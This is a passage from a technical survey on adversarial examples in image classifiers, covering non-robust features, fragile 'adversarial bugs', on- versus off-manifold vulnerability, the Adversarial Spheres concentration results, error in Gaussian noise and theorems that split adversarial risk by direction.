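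These numbers are evidence against the view that off-manifold weakness is unrelated to generalization. In the earlier three-pixel example, the last two pixels are equal in every clean image. Suppose an attack encodes the target class in the difference between them. A new classifier trained on the attacked images would learn to use that difference, so it could only guess on clean images, where the difference is always zero. For the new network to classify clean photographs, the perturbations must contain something that also varies between clean photographs of different classes. At least part of what makes the original network vulnerable therefore also helps it score well on the test set.

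Non-robust features could also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbed images made with one ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images.

They also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until an adversarially trained network gave it the same internal representation as the training image. Ordinary training on the new images produced some robustness. In a replication by Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accuracy under attack was 42.2% at a budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% after training on the original images. At 8/255 it was only 2.0%, compared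 with 61.6% after adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that attacks on the network trained on the new images still mostly used non-robust features, which suggests that it had learned them from the supposedly robust images.

### Perturbations that contain no useful features

In a reply published the same year, Preetum Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also build adversarial examples without useful features. The attack works on one network while holding a group of separately trained networks to the original answer. In the notation of Crawford and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, it minimizes

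$$L(f(x),\,t)+L(\tilde f(x),\,y),$$

where f is the network under attack and f̃ is the average of the others. The result fools f but usually doesn't transfer. The table shows the clean test accuracy of networks trained on relabelled CIFAR-10 images, with ordinary and with non-transferring perturbations.

| Target class | Ordinary attack, Ilyas and colleagues | Ordinary attack, Crawford and colleagues | Non-transferring attack, Crawford and colleagues |
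|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3% | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Set by the original class | 43.7% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

The accuracies in the last column are close to chance, so a network learns almost nothing about real images from these perturbations. Ilyas's group accepts the result and points out that its experiments show that non-robust features cause vulnerability but don't rule out other causes.

Crawford's group calls these non-transferring examples adversarial bugs and found that they are fragile. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, the bugs kept their false label only 3.9% of the time, compared with 95.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. The network returned the bugs to their original class in 85.7% of cases.

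To find out how common bugs are in ordinary attacks, they trained four more copies of the target network from different random starting weights. An attack has used a feature if the attacked image changes the copies' predictions as much as they would change between real images of the two classes. The attacked image is a bug if it barely changes their predictions, which in the table below means by less than a tenth of that amount.

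| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on an ordinary network used features that the copies shared. Bugs still exist at larger budgets, since any perturbation that works at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255. But PGD keeps raising the loss after the first error, and shared features apparently raise it more than bugs do. On an adversarially trained network, bugs made up 36.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

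The measure rests on the assumption that whatever the copies share comes from the data. But the copies also share an architecture, which could give them common quirks that don't help predict anything about real images. The relabelling experiments support the assumption for pure bugs and pure features, but Crawford's group expects most adversarial examples to fall between these extremes.

Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small, predictive parts of visible objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test than Ilyas's group did, arguing that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. A pattern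 could help a classifier predict one set of labels and still fail that test.

### How an attack can do both

An attack can leave the manifold by using a real feature. In the FONTS dataset, the surface for one letter in one font has only six tangent directions. The straight path from an A towards a B is therefore mostly perpendicular to the A's surface, even though it follows a real difference between the letters. A small step along this path ends off the manifold, in the empty space between the two letters' surfaces.

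A two-number example shows how one altered image can look abnormal by likelihood and still teach a network something true. Let u be the strength of an obvious shape and v the strength of a faint texture. In class A they are normally distributed around 1 and 0.02, and in class B around −1 and −0.02. The standard deviations are 0.25 for u and 0.005 for v. Each number is typically four standard deviations from zero, so each identifies the class equally well, with an error rate of about 0.003%. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of

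$$16u + 800v,$$

with a positive score for class A. The large weight on v makes up for its small scale.

A typical A image, (1, 0.02), scores 32. An attacker who can change each number by 0.05 turns it into (0.95, −0.03), which scores −8.8, so the classifier answers B. The shape of an A with the texture of a B almost never occurs in the data, and the density at this point is about 10^14 times lower than at the centre of either class, so a likelihood test would flag it. But if we repeat the relabelling experiment with random targets, the texture always matches the new label and the shape does not predict it. A new classifier therefore learns to use the texture, v, and gets more than 99.99% of clean images right.

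As in Tsipras's toy dataset, whether the classifier is wrong depends on how one defines the true label. Under the data distribution, the altered image is about 44 million times more likely to be a B than an A, but a person who sees only the shape would still call it an A.

If most attacks at the usual budgets work like this, that would help explain why extra training data lowered test error in Stutz and colleagues' experiment but barely reduced the success of pixel attacks. More data would not push a network to stop using a faint texture that really predicts the class.

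## Is vulnerability on the manifold the same thing as generalization error?

Stutz and colleagues describe on-manifold robustness as "essentially generalization". The phrase could mean three things:

- Every on-manifold adversarial example is an input the classifier would get wrong if it turned up in a test set.
- On-manifold attacks succeed less often as test error falls.
- The error rate under an on-manifold attack equals the test error.

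An on-manifold adversarial example is almost by definition a possible test error, since it lies on the manifold, keeps its true label and is misclassified. A single image has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so it adds nothing to the test error by itself. But a network's outputs change continuously, so a small patch of misclassified images normally surrounds it, and that patch has positive probability. The argument fails only if the attacker's model of the manifold is wrong and the image could never occur.

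In an experiment, Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as test error fell, most clearly on letters and digits. However, the attack success rate and the test error are not equal.

### An average and a worst case

Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Test error is the probability μ(E) that a random input lands in E. An attacker with budget ε needs less, because an input that lands within ε of E is close enough. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, therefore define the error rate under attack as the probability of an expanded set:

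$$\text{test error}=\mu(E),\qquad \text{error under attack}=\mu(E_\varepsilon),$$

where E_ε contains every point that has a member of E within distance ε. The two rates must agree when ε is zero. For larger budgets, the gap depends on how the errors are arranged.

Suppose the data are spread evenly around a circle of circumference 1, and a classifier gets 1% of the circle wrong. If the errors form a single arc, an attacker who can move a point by up to 0.005 along the circle can reach an error from 2% of starting points. If they form 100 evenly spaced arcs, each 0.0001 long, the gaps between them are 0.0099 long and the same attacker can reach an error from anywhere. Both classifiers have a test error of 1%, but their error rates under attack are 2% and 100%.

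On a circle, a classifier can limit the damage by keeping its errors in one place. This works much less well in high dimensions.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with the Adversarial Spheres dataset, which consists of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each data point is equally likely to come from either sphere and lies at a random position on it, and the classifier has to identify the sphere. The radius determines the true label, so it is always clear whether an attack has changed it.

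"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors. It then attacked the network with PGD, rescaling the point to its original length after each step to keep it on its sphere. This attack did find errors, and on the inner sphere the average distance from a random point to the nearest error it found was 0.18. Two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and even the closest pair among 10,000 such points was 1.25 apart.

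The group also proved that any classifier with a small error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points. The argument has three steps:

1. Among all error sets of a given size, the one that is farthest from the other points on average is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. This is a known isoperimetric result.
2. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is approximately normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n. For n = 500 this is 0.045, so almost the whole sphere lies close to the equator, whichever direction one takes as the pole.
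3. A cap that contains a share μ of the sphere therefore starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. This height is approximately the average distance to the cap.

For an error rate of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09, and the distance is

$$\frac{3.09}{\sqrt{500}}\approx 0.14 .$$

At a test error of 0.1%, an attacker who can move points by 0.14 along the sphere would thus succeed from about half of all starting points if the errors form a cap, and from more if they do not.

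| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest average distance to an error (n = 500) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

Doubling the distance of 0.14 would require an error rate of about 1 in 3 billion. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three architectures and five training-set sizes, and found average distances close to this theoretical limit. On this dataset, the test error largely determines how vulnerable a network is on the manifold, even though the two error rates differ greatly.

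### A network that is right on average

A simpler network in the same paper shows how a classifier can be almost perfect on random points and still have errors near them. It squares its hidden units, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In suitably rotated coordinates z, it assigns a point to the outer sphere when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 > 1 .$$

The network makes no errors if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 values of α were in this range. After training on one million, well over half were outside it, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random test points, and its estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower.

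A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the sum is close to the average of the α values, and coefficients that are too high offset others that are too low. An attacker moves the point towards an axis whose coefficient is too high or too low, where the other coefficients no longer offset the error.

Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and continued training, which minimizes the average loss. The average loss on test data kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

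### How far the spheres resemble images

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, object that the spheres were under-sampled. By the same normal approximation, even with 25 million training points on each sphere, a new point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.2 from its nearest training point, while the gap between the spheres is 0.3. The errors may therefore reflect a lack of data rather than a general property of classifiers. In their own experiments, they sampled simple shapes densely, including two circles with 1,000 training points each. They argue that adversarial examples exist even when a network classifies the whole manifold correctly.

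The objection limits what the experiment shows about images, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which holds for any classifier that makes errors on the sphere, whatever their cause. The amount of data also isn't the only factor, since the quadratic network reached a perfect solution with the same 50 million points.

The spheres also differ from images in their dimensions. Each sphere has 499 intrinsic dimensions and a codimension of 1, while CIFAR-10 has an estimated intrinsic dimension of about two dozen and a codimension of about three thousand. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the first experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors, although it might have missed some.

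Real images also vary much more in some directions than in others, so a classifier's errors can lie farther from most images. For MNIST, the group constructed an error set beyond a flat cut across the direction of greatest variance. It contains 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to the set is 6.59. A convolutional network with a lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A similar cut across a direction with little variance gave a set that is a hundred times rarer than the first, with 0.01% of the images, but almost eighty times closer, at an average distance of 0.084.

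Prescott and colleagues estimated how robust a classifier could be on real datasets despite having some test error. They searched for regions with a flat boundary that contain a given share of the images and take in as few more as possible when expanded by ε. On CIFAR-10, with a pixel budget of 8/255, they found that the limit on robust accuracy is above 93%, while the best model on RobustBench reaches only about 74%. The estimate shows only that a suitable error set exists, and it may be impossible to train a classifier that has it. Still, the result is strong evidence that concentration of measure, the geometric effect behind the sphere theorem, does not force image classifiers to be as vulnerable as they are. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had already concluded that concentration is not the only cause of this vulnerability.

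*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated, meaning that most of its probability falls in a small part of the input space. Images probably meet this condition, because nearly all pixel patterns look like static.

### Errors within a known training distribution

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) separated accuracy from vulnerability more directly in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They drew two classes of points from boxes in N dimensions. Every coordinate is between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other, so any single coordinate is enough to tell them apart. They attacked only networks with more than 99% test accuracy. Their evolutionary search tried nearby points, kept the most promising and sampled again around them, while staying within the box of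 the original class.

Until the training set was very large, the search found an error near almost every correctly classified point. Beyond that size, the search began to fail. The number of training points needed for this rose almost a hundredfold from 20 to 100 dimensions, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million points were not enough. These results support the under-sampling objection, since enough data can remove on-manifold errors, but the amount needed grows steeply with dimension.

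They also took one robust network, trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, and varied one source of randomness at a time. The search's average success rate was 14% when they repeated it on the same network, 8% when they retrained the network on newly sampled data, and 99% when they retrained it from different random starting weights. Networks with more than 99% test accuracy can therefore differ greatly in on-manifold vulnerability, even when they learned the same task from the same amount of data.

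Adding 20,000 of the errors to a training set of 100,000 points in 100 dimensions did not help, and the search still found an error every time. On-manifold adversarial training, which improved accuracy on FONTS, instead finds new errors in the current network at every step.

Madan and colleagues then did the same with about 500,000 rendered images of 3D objects in 11 categories. Comparable photographs with known camera settings would be hard to collect. They chose the camera and lighting settings at random from fixed ranges, so they knew the distribution exactly. Starting from a correctly classified image, they searched nearby camera or lighting settings for one that caused a misclassification.

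| Network | Test accuracy | Success rate, camera | Success rate, lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

For the ordinary ResNet18, the successful camera changes averaged only 1.83% of the possible range. Its error rate is 25% on random images. Combining this with the attack's 71% success rate gives an error rate of about 78% under attack.

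The more accurate networks were generally harder to fool, which supports the link between test error and on-manifold vulnerability. But the table has only seven networks, and the three least accurate are all transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The pattern may reflect architecture as much as accuracy.

Madan and colleagues think in-distribution errors arise because most points in high dimensions are close to the true boundary between classes, so a network that misplaces the boundary slightly misclassifies many of them. In the box experiment, plots around the attacked points showed errors in one continuous region near the edge of the class rather than in scattered spikes. They could not draw such plots for the rendered objects because the boundary between two kinds of object is hard to define.

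### Where the errors on squiggles lie

The self-crossing curves of Kindermans and Staats do have a computable boundary. In the version they analysed most, a code of 1,200 numbers sets the size, frequency and phase of 300 sine waves, whose sum traces the curve. A program computes 100 points on the curve, joins them with straight lines and checks whether any of the lines cross. It then shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest point. Each image has 3,600 pixels, but the 100 points have only 200 coordinates, so the images have at most 200 intrinsic dimensions.

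The task needs a lot of data. Test accuracy was 89.35% with about 33,000 different training curves, 97.95% with about 2 million and 98.75% with 66 million. For the network trained on 66 million curves, the strongest latent-space attack raised the error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%, a factor of about 4, and the pixel attack raised it by a factor of about 70. The error rate under on-manifold attack is higher than the test error, but much closer to it than on the spheres.

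Most of the ordinary mistakes were close to the true class boundary, which helps explain this result. As in the circle with one bad arc, an attacker can reach the errors from images near the boundary but has few within reach elsewhere. Their location also explains why the successful on-manifold attacks ended closer to the boundary than typical images but farther from it than ordinary mistakes. Kindermans and Staats call such errors excusable, because a person would also find many of these curves hard to judge.

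They measured distance from the boundary using the gradients of a second network, trained on a different family of curves, so that the measurement would be less likely to share the errors of the network under study. The program then checked whether the true label had changed. The distances are upper bounds, because a better search might have found a shorter path.

The 5.2% may be too low. The attack raises the loss for the original label but doesn't ensure that the label stays correct, so it can push a curve across the true boundary to a place where the classifier's new answer is right. An attack that stayed on the original side might find more errors. Using one budget for all images also weakens the attack, because an attacker could pick the best budget for each image.

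The pixel attack fooled this network on easy and hard curves alike. After the network was trained on noisy images, the attack rarely succeeded, and the remaining errors were close to the true boundary. Once altered images were part of the training distribution, errors on them therefore looked like ordinary generalization errors. On images with twice the resolution, noise training gave an accuracy of 96.50% under the same attack and 88.52% at twice the budget, which allows the same average change per pixel as at the original resolution.

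### Test error in noise

This suggests that off-manifold errors might also be generalization errors, but on a wider distribution than clean images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell make a similar point about the epsilon-tube. A classifier is robust when it is correct everywhere in the tube, so they think the problem of robustness is "rightly seen as one of generalization".

By itself, the claim that vulnerability on the manifold is generalization error is partly a choice of words, because any error is a generalization error under some distribution that includes it. The claim becomes testable if the error rate on randomly altered images, measured without an attacker, predicts the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

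Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested this with Gaussian noise. Suppose an image is at distance D from a flat decision boundary, and we add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it is a single normal number with standard deviation σ. The noisy image crosses the boundary when this number exceeds D, so the error rate in noise, μ, and the distance are linked by

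$$\mu=\Phi(-D/\sigma),\qquad D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. The number of pixels does not appear in this formula, but it affects the length of the noise. On CIFAR-10, a typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. Random changes of that length cause an error only 1% of the time, while a change straight toward the boundary causes one at less than a twentieth of that length.

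Real decision boundaries aren't flat, but a theorem covers part of the general case. For any error set with a given probability under the noise, the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most the D in the formula, and a flat boundary achieves that maximum. To raise the median distance to 0.5 at σ = 0.1, a classifier would have to make fewer than about 3 errors per 10 million noisy images.

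The theorem doesn't cover the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. Suppose a classifier errs only on images more than 5.71 away from a particular CIFAR-10 image. About 1% of noisy versions with σ = 0.1 would fall in this region, so the error rate in noise is the same as before. But the nearest error would be 5.71 from the clean image instead of 0.23. A typical noisy image would still be close to an error, because it is about 5.54 from the clean image.

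For clean images, the link is therefore empirical. Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each image's error rate was 1% and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images were close to the flat-boundary prediction. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any class found a much closer error, at 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong class is not enough to estimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

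Adversarial training and training on noisy images both lowered the error rate in noise and moved the nearest errors farther away. Several failed defences that Ford and colleagues tested did not improve accuracy in noise, so measuring that accuracy is an easy way to check a claimed defence. An adversarially trained MNIST network, whose decision boundary was not close to flat, was an exception. It resisted small attacks without becoming more accurate in noise.

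Errors on noisy images also show an ordinary generalization gap. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, it reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. An ordinary network reaches 95% on clean test images. Training with noise worked much better on the squiggles, probably in part because that network was trained on 66 million different images with exact labels.

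These results fit Stutz and colleagues' finding that pixel attacks succeed at about the same rate whatever the test error. They measured test error on clean images, and a classifier can improve on those without improving on noisy ones, or improve on noisy images while getting worse on images altered in other ways. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. Generalization error off the manifold therefore depends on which altered images one includes.

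## Can total vulnerability be split into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part?

On-manifold errors tend to fall as test error falls, but pixel attacks on ordinary networks still succeed. It would therefore be useful to know how much of a classifier's error rate under attack comes from on-manifold directions and how much from off-manifold ones.

*Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) divides the error rate under attack into natural error and boundary error, the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within reach of the decision boundary. These two add up exactly to the total because each vulnerable input is either already misclassified or not. A split by direction isn't guaranteed to add up this way, because an input may be vulnerable along the manifold, away from it, in both ways, or only to a mixture of the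 two.

### Risk by direction

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, proved how the risks in different directions are related. They consider two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and a continuous score s(x) whose sign is the classifier's answer. An input counts as an error when y·s(x) ≤ 0. With M for the manifold and N_x for the set of directions normal to it at x, the four risks are

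$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{std}} &= \Pr[\,y\,s(x)\le 0\,]\\
R_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon) &= \Pr[\,y\,s(x')\le 0 \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|<\varepsilon\,]\\
R_{\text{in}}(\varepsilon) &= \Pr[\,y\,s(x')\le 0 \text{ for some } x'\in M \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\,]\\
R_{\text{nor}}(\varepsilon) &= \Pr[\,y\,s(x')\le 0 \text{ for some } x'\ne x \text{ with } x'-x\in N_x,\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\,]
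\end{aligned}$$

These are the standard risk (ordinary test error), the adversarial risk (the error rate under an unconstrained attack), the in-manifold risk and the normal risk. An unconstrained attacker can make any move that the two restricted attackers can, so the adversarial risk is at least as large as either restricted risk. An upper bound needs three assumptions:

- Every clean input lies exactly on a smooth manifold of finite extent. Labels may be random, but no noise pushes inputs off the manifold.
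- The budget ε is below a constant Δ that depends on the manifold's shape. Every point within Δ of the manifold must have a single nearest point on it. For a circle of radius 1, Δ is 1, because the centre is equally close to the whole circle.
- The decision boundary has no thickness, so there are points of both predicted classes arbitrarily close to each of its points.

The proof takes a misclassified altered input x′ and finds the nearest point on the manifold, x″. The original x is on the manifold and within ε of x′, so x″ is also within ε of x′, and therefore within 2ε of x. If the classifier is wrong at x″, then x has an on-manifold error within 2ε. If it is right at x″, then x″ has an adversarial example in a normal direction, though x itself may not. The result is

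$$R_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon)\;\le\; R_{\text{std}}+R_{\text{nor}}(\varepsilon)+R_{\text{in}}(2\varepsilon)+R_{\text{near}}(\varepsilon).$$

The last term, the nearby-normal risk, is the probability that an input has no error in its own normal directions and none within 2ε along the manifold, but has a neighbour within 2ε that is vulnerable in a normal direction. If the normal risk is exactly zero, this term is also zero, and the bound simplifies to R_std + R_in(2ε).

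The terms on the right are not shares of the adversarial risk. An input that the classifier already gets wrong counts towards the standard, normal and in-manifold risks, so the bound can include it three times. The in-manifold term also allows perturbations up to twice the attacker's budget.

### Why a diagonal step can succeed alone

Suppose a manifold is flat, and a classifier's score falls by at most 3 per unit of distance along it and by at most 4 per unit in a normal direction. With a perturbation of length 0.1, an attacker can lower the score by up to 0.3 along the manifold or 0.4 in the normal direction. A diagonal step of 0.06 along the manifold and 0.08 in the normal direction also has length 0.1, but it lowers the score by 0.5. A correctly classified input with a score of 0.45 therefore stays correctly classified under both restricted attacks but is misclassified under the diagonal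 one.

Zhang and colleagues construct an extreme case in which nearly all the adversarial risk comes from diagonal steps. The data lie on a line segment from 0 to 1 in the plane, and all belong to one class. The classifier is right everywhere on the segment. Above it, the classifier predicts the wrong class from height 1 upward and in n narrow spikes that reach down to height ε/2. The sketch shows three spikes for ε = 0.1, not to scale. The pattern is mirrored below the segment.

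```
1.00  -----+ +-----------+ +-----------+ +-----
           | |           | |           | |
           | |           | |           | |
0.05       +-+           +-+           +-+
                        /
                       /
0.00  ================x========================
```

Each spike is 1/n² wide, so together they cover 1/n of the segment. With 100 spikes and a budget of 0.1, the three attacks do very differently:

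- Moving along the segment never reaches an error, so the in-manifold risk is zero.
- Moving straight up reaches an error only from directly beneath a spike, so the normal risk is 1%.
- Moving diagonally reaches an error from every point. The nearest spike is less than 0.01 away sideways, and a step of about 0.051 is enough, so the adversarial risk is 100%.

Adding more spikes brings the normal risk arbitrarily close to zero while the adversarial risk stays at 100%. The paper's abstract describes both restricted risks as zero, but its own theorem rules this out, because the adversarial risk would then be zero too. A continuous classifier's spikes must have some width, so a few inputs always lie beneath one.

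The successful steps in this example tilt at most about 11 degrees from vertical, so most people would call this an off-manifold weakness. The normal risk does not count it because the definition requires an exact right angle at each input, so the example is a stronger argument against this measure than against the idea of off-manifold vulnerability.

### Tests on circles and flat squares

The paper checks the bound on four synthetic datasets with 1,000 training points each. Two use a circle in the plane, one divided into halves and the other into quarters with alternating labels. The other two use a flat square in three-dimensional space, one divided by a sine curve and the other by a sine curve and a straight line. The bound held throughout, but it was loose. On the circle divided into quarters, it reached 100% at budgets where the measured adversarial risk was between 31% and 39%.

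The results for the circle with two halves are easy to compare with a perfect classifier, whose decision boundary is the vertical line through the centre. The last column is calculated from the geometry and does not appear in the paper. The measured values come from a network trained on random perturbations in the normal direction.

| Budget | Measured adversarial risk | Upper bound | Adversarial risk of a perfect classifier |
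|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.2 | 12.8% | 40.9% | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | 19.8% | 45.1% | 19.4% |

Nearly all the measured risk would remain even if the network made no mistakes, because the definitions compare the classifier's answer with the original input's label even when the perturbation has changed the true label. So although the tests confirm the inequality, they provide little evidence about errors on perturbed inputs that keep their true label. Stutz and colleagues' definition of an on-manifold adversarial example excludes inputs whose true label has changed.

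Training only on normal perturbations did not lower the adversarial risk either. On the square with a single curved boundary, at a budget of 0.5, the risk was 24.7% after ordinary training, 25.0% after training only on normal perturbations, and 18.6% after full adversarial training.

A longer version of the paper, *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, adds tests on real images. It estimates the directions with a method from *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018), which gives tangent and normal perturbations separate budgets. It also suggests a possible "free lunch", in which removing the normal risk would improve robustness without reducing accuracy. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it assumes a normal risk of zero without showing that training can get there or what would be lost in doing so. Δ is also unknown for photographs,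 so the usual budgets may be too large for the theorem to apply.

### Exact results for Gaussian data

Xiao and colleagues get exact formulas by assuming much more about the data. Their two classes are normal distributions with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix, with variance λ_i along principal axis i. If only q of the variances are above zero, the data fill a q-dimensional subspace, so the manifold is known exactly. The classifier estimates the mean and variances by maximum likelihood from unlimited data. It then weights the coordinate along axis i by μ_i/λ_i and predicts the class from the sign of the weighted sum.

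The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable an input is. The excess risk is how much an attack raises the average loss.

For a latent-space attack on this exact manifold, the excess risk has a simple interpretation. The codes have variance 1 along each of the q axes, so a typical code has length √q. The loss is half the squared length of the code plus a constant, so the best attack pushes the code straight away from the centre. With a latent budget η, the excess risk is about

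$$\eta\sqrt{q}+\tfrac12\eta^2 .$$

The theorem uses a penalty Λ on the squared length of the perturbation, so a larger Λ means a smaller attack. In the theorem's statement, the excess risk shrinks as q/Λ², but the formula in the proof shrinks only as q/Λ. Small on-manifold attacks therefore raise the loss more than the stated rate implies.

The eigenspace attack pays for distance in pixels instead of distance in the code. Its excess risk is

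$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left[\left(1+\frac{1}{\Lambda\lambda_i-1}\right)^2-1\right].$$

With Λ = 2, an axis with variance 4 adds about 0.15 to the loss and an axis with variance 1 adds 1.5, so attacks raise the loss most easily along low-variance axes. The variance is zero outside the subspace, so the excess risk is infinite if the attacker can leave it. Unconstrained attacks on this loss therefore concentrate on off-manifold directions.

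Such an attack may still cause no errors. If both classes have the same mean along a low-variance axis, the classifier's weight on that axis is zero, so moving along it doesn't change its prediction.

Two further theorems describe the result of adversarial training. To get a closed-form solution, Xiao and colleagues change the problem so that the perturbations meet the budget on average, and not for each input separately. Training against unconstrained attacks leaves the fitted means unchanged and gives each axis the variance

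$$\lambda_i^{\text{adv}}=\frac{\lambda_i}{2}+\frac1\Lambda+\frac{\lambda_i}{2}\sqrt{1+\frac{4}{\Lambda\lambda_i}} .$$

Adversarial training increases the variance along every axis by between 1/Λ and 2/Λ, and the increase is largest along the axes that already vary most. Relative to the original variance, however, the increase is largest along the low-variance axes. The relative increase determines the effect on the classifier, because the classifier divides by the variance.

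The earlier example, with an obvious shape u and a faint texture v, shows how large this effect can be. The table applies the formula with Λ = 400, which corresponds to a typical perturbation length of about 0.05.

| | Shape, u | Texture, v |
|---|---|---|
| Variance before | 0.0625 | 0.000025 |
| Variance after | 0.0674 | 0.0028 |
| Increase in variance | 0.0049 | 0.0027 |
| Ratio, after to before | 1.08 | 110 |
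| Classifier's weight before | 16 | 800 |
| Classifier's weight after | 14.8 | 7.2 |

Before training, changing both numbers by 0.05 made the classifier label a typical A as a B. After training, the same change lowers the score only from about 15.0 to 13.9. The attack now fails because the classifier barely uses the texture. But the texture was a good predictor, so using it less raises the error rate on clean inputs from about 8 in a billion to about 3 in 100,000.

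On-manifold adversarial training has a different effect. If the data lie exactly in the subspace, it multiplies every variance within the subspace by the same factor,

$$\frac12+\frac1\Lambda+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac1\Lambda}.$$

A common factor does not change the sign of the weighted sum, so on-manifold training changes no predictions in this model. The model therefore cannot reproduce Stutz's finding that such training lowers test error. With unlimited data, the ordinary classifier is already the most accurate one possible, so on-manifold training cannot improve its accuracy.

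These theorems don't show what happens on curved manifolds or in deep networks. On curved manifolds, they have the same limitation as the eigenspace attack, which relies on a single covariance matrix for each class. A deep network doesn't fit a normal distribution to the data, and no such formula ties its sensitivity to the variances. Xiao and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks increased the variance of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images along the lowest-variance axes. This is consistent with the formula, but random noise would have a similar effect, because it adds equal variance to every axis and the increase is most visible where the variance was small.

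### Reading an attack by direction

The split is more useful for examining a particular attack. Given an estimate of the tangent space at x, one can divide a perturbation into tangential and normal parts and try each alone, as Kindermans and Staats did with their noise-trained network. This test may not trace the error to one part, because both may be needed to cause it. In the flat example above, the two parts of the diagonal step lower the score by 0.18 and 0.32, for a total of 0.5, but neither part alone changes the answer.

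Attacks on photographs seem to have both an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2024) estimated tangent directions on CIFAR-10 by varying one number of an autoencoder's code at a time and recording how the decoded image changed. Perturbations that attacked an ordinary network made angles of 57 to 81 degrees with the tangent space, averaging 74. At 74 degrees, about 8% of a perturbation's squared length is tangential. If the code contains fewer than about 230 numbers, this is a larger share than a random direction would have.

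In each batch, Yi's group trains on attacked versions of the half of the images whose perturbations have the longest tangential parts, and on clean versions of the other half. They report that this raises clean accuracy while maintaining robustness. The method only needs to rank the perturbations, so it doesn't matter that the two kinds of risk don't sum to the total.

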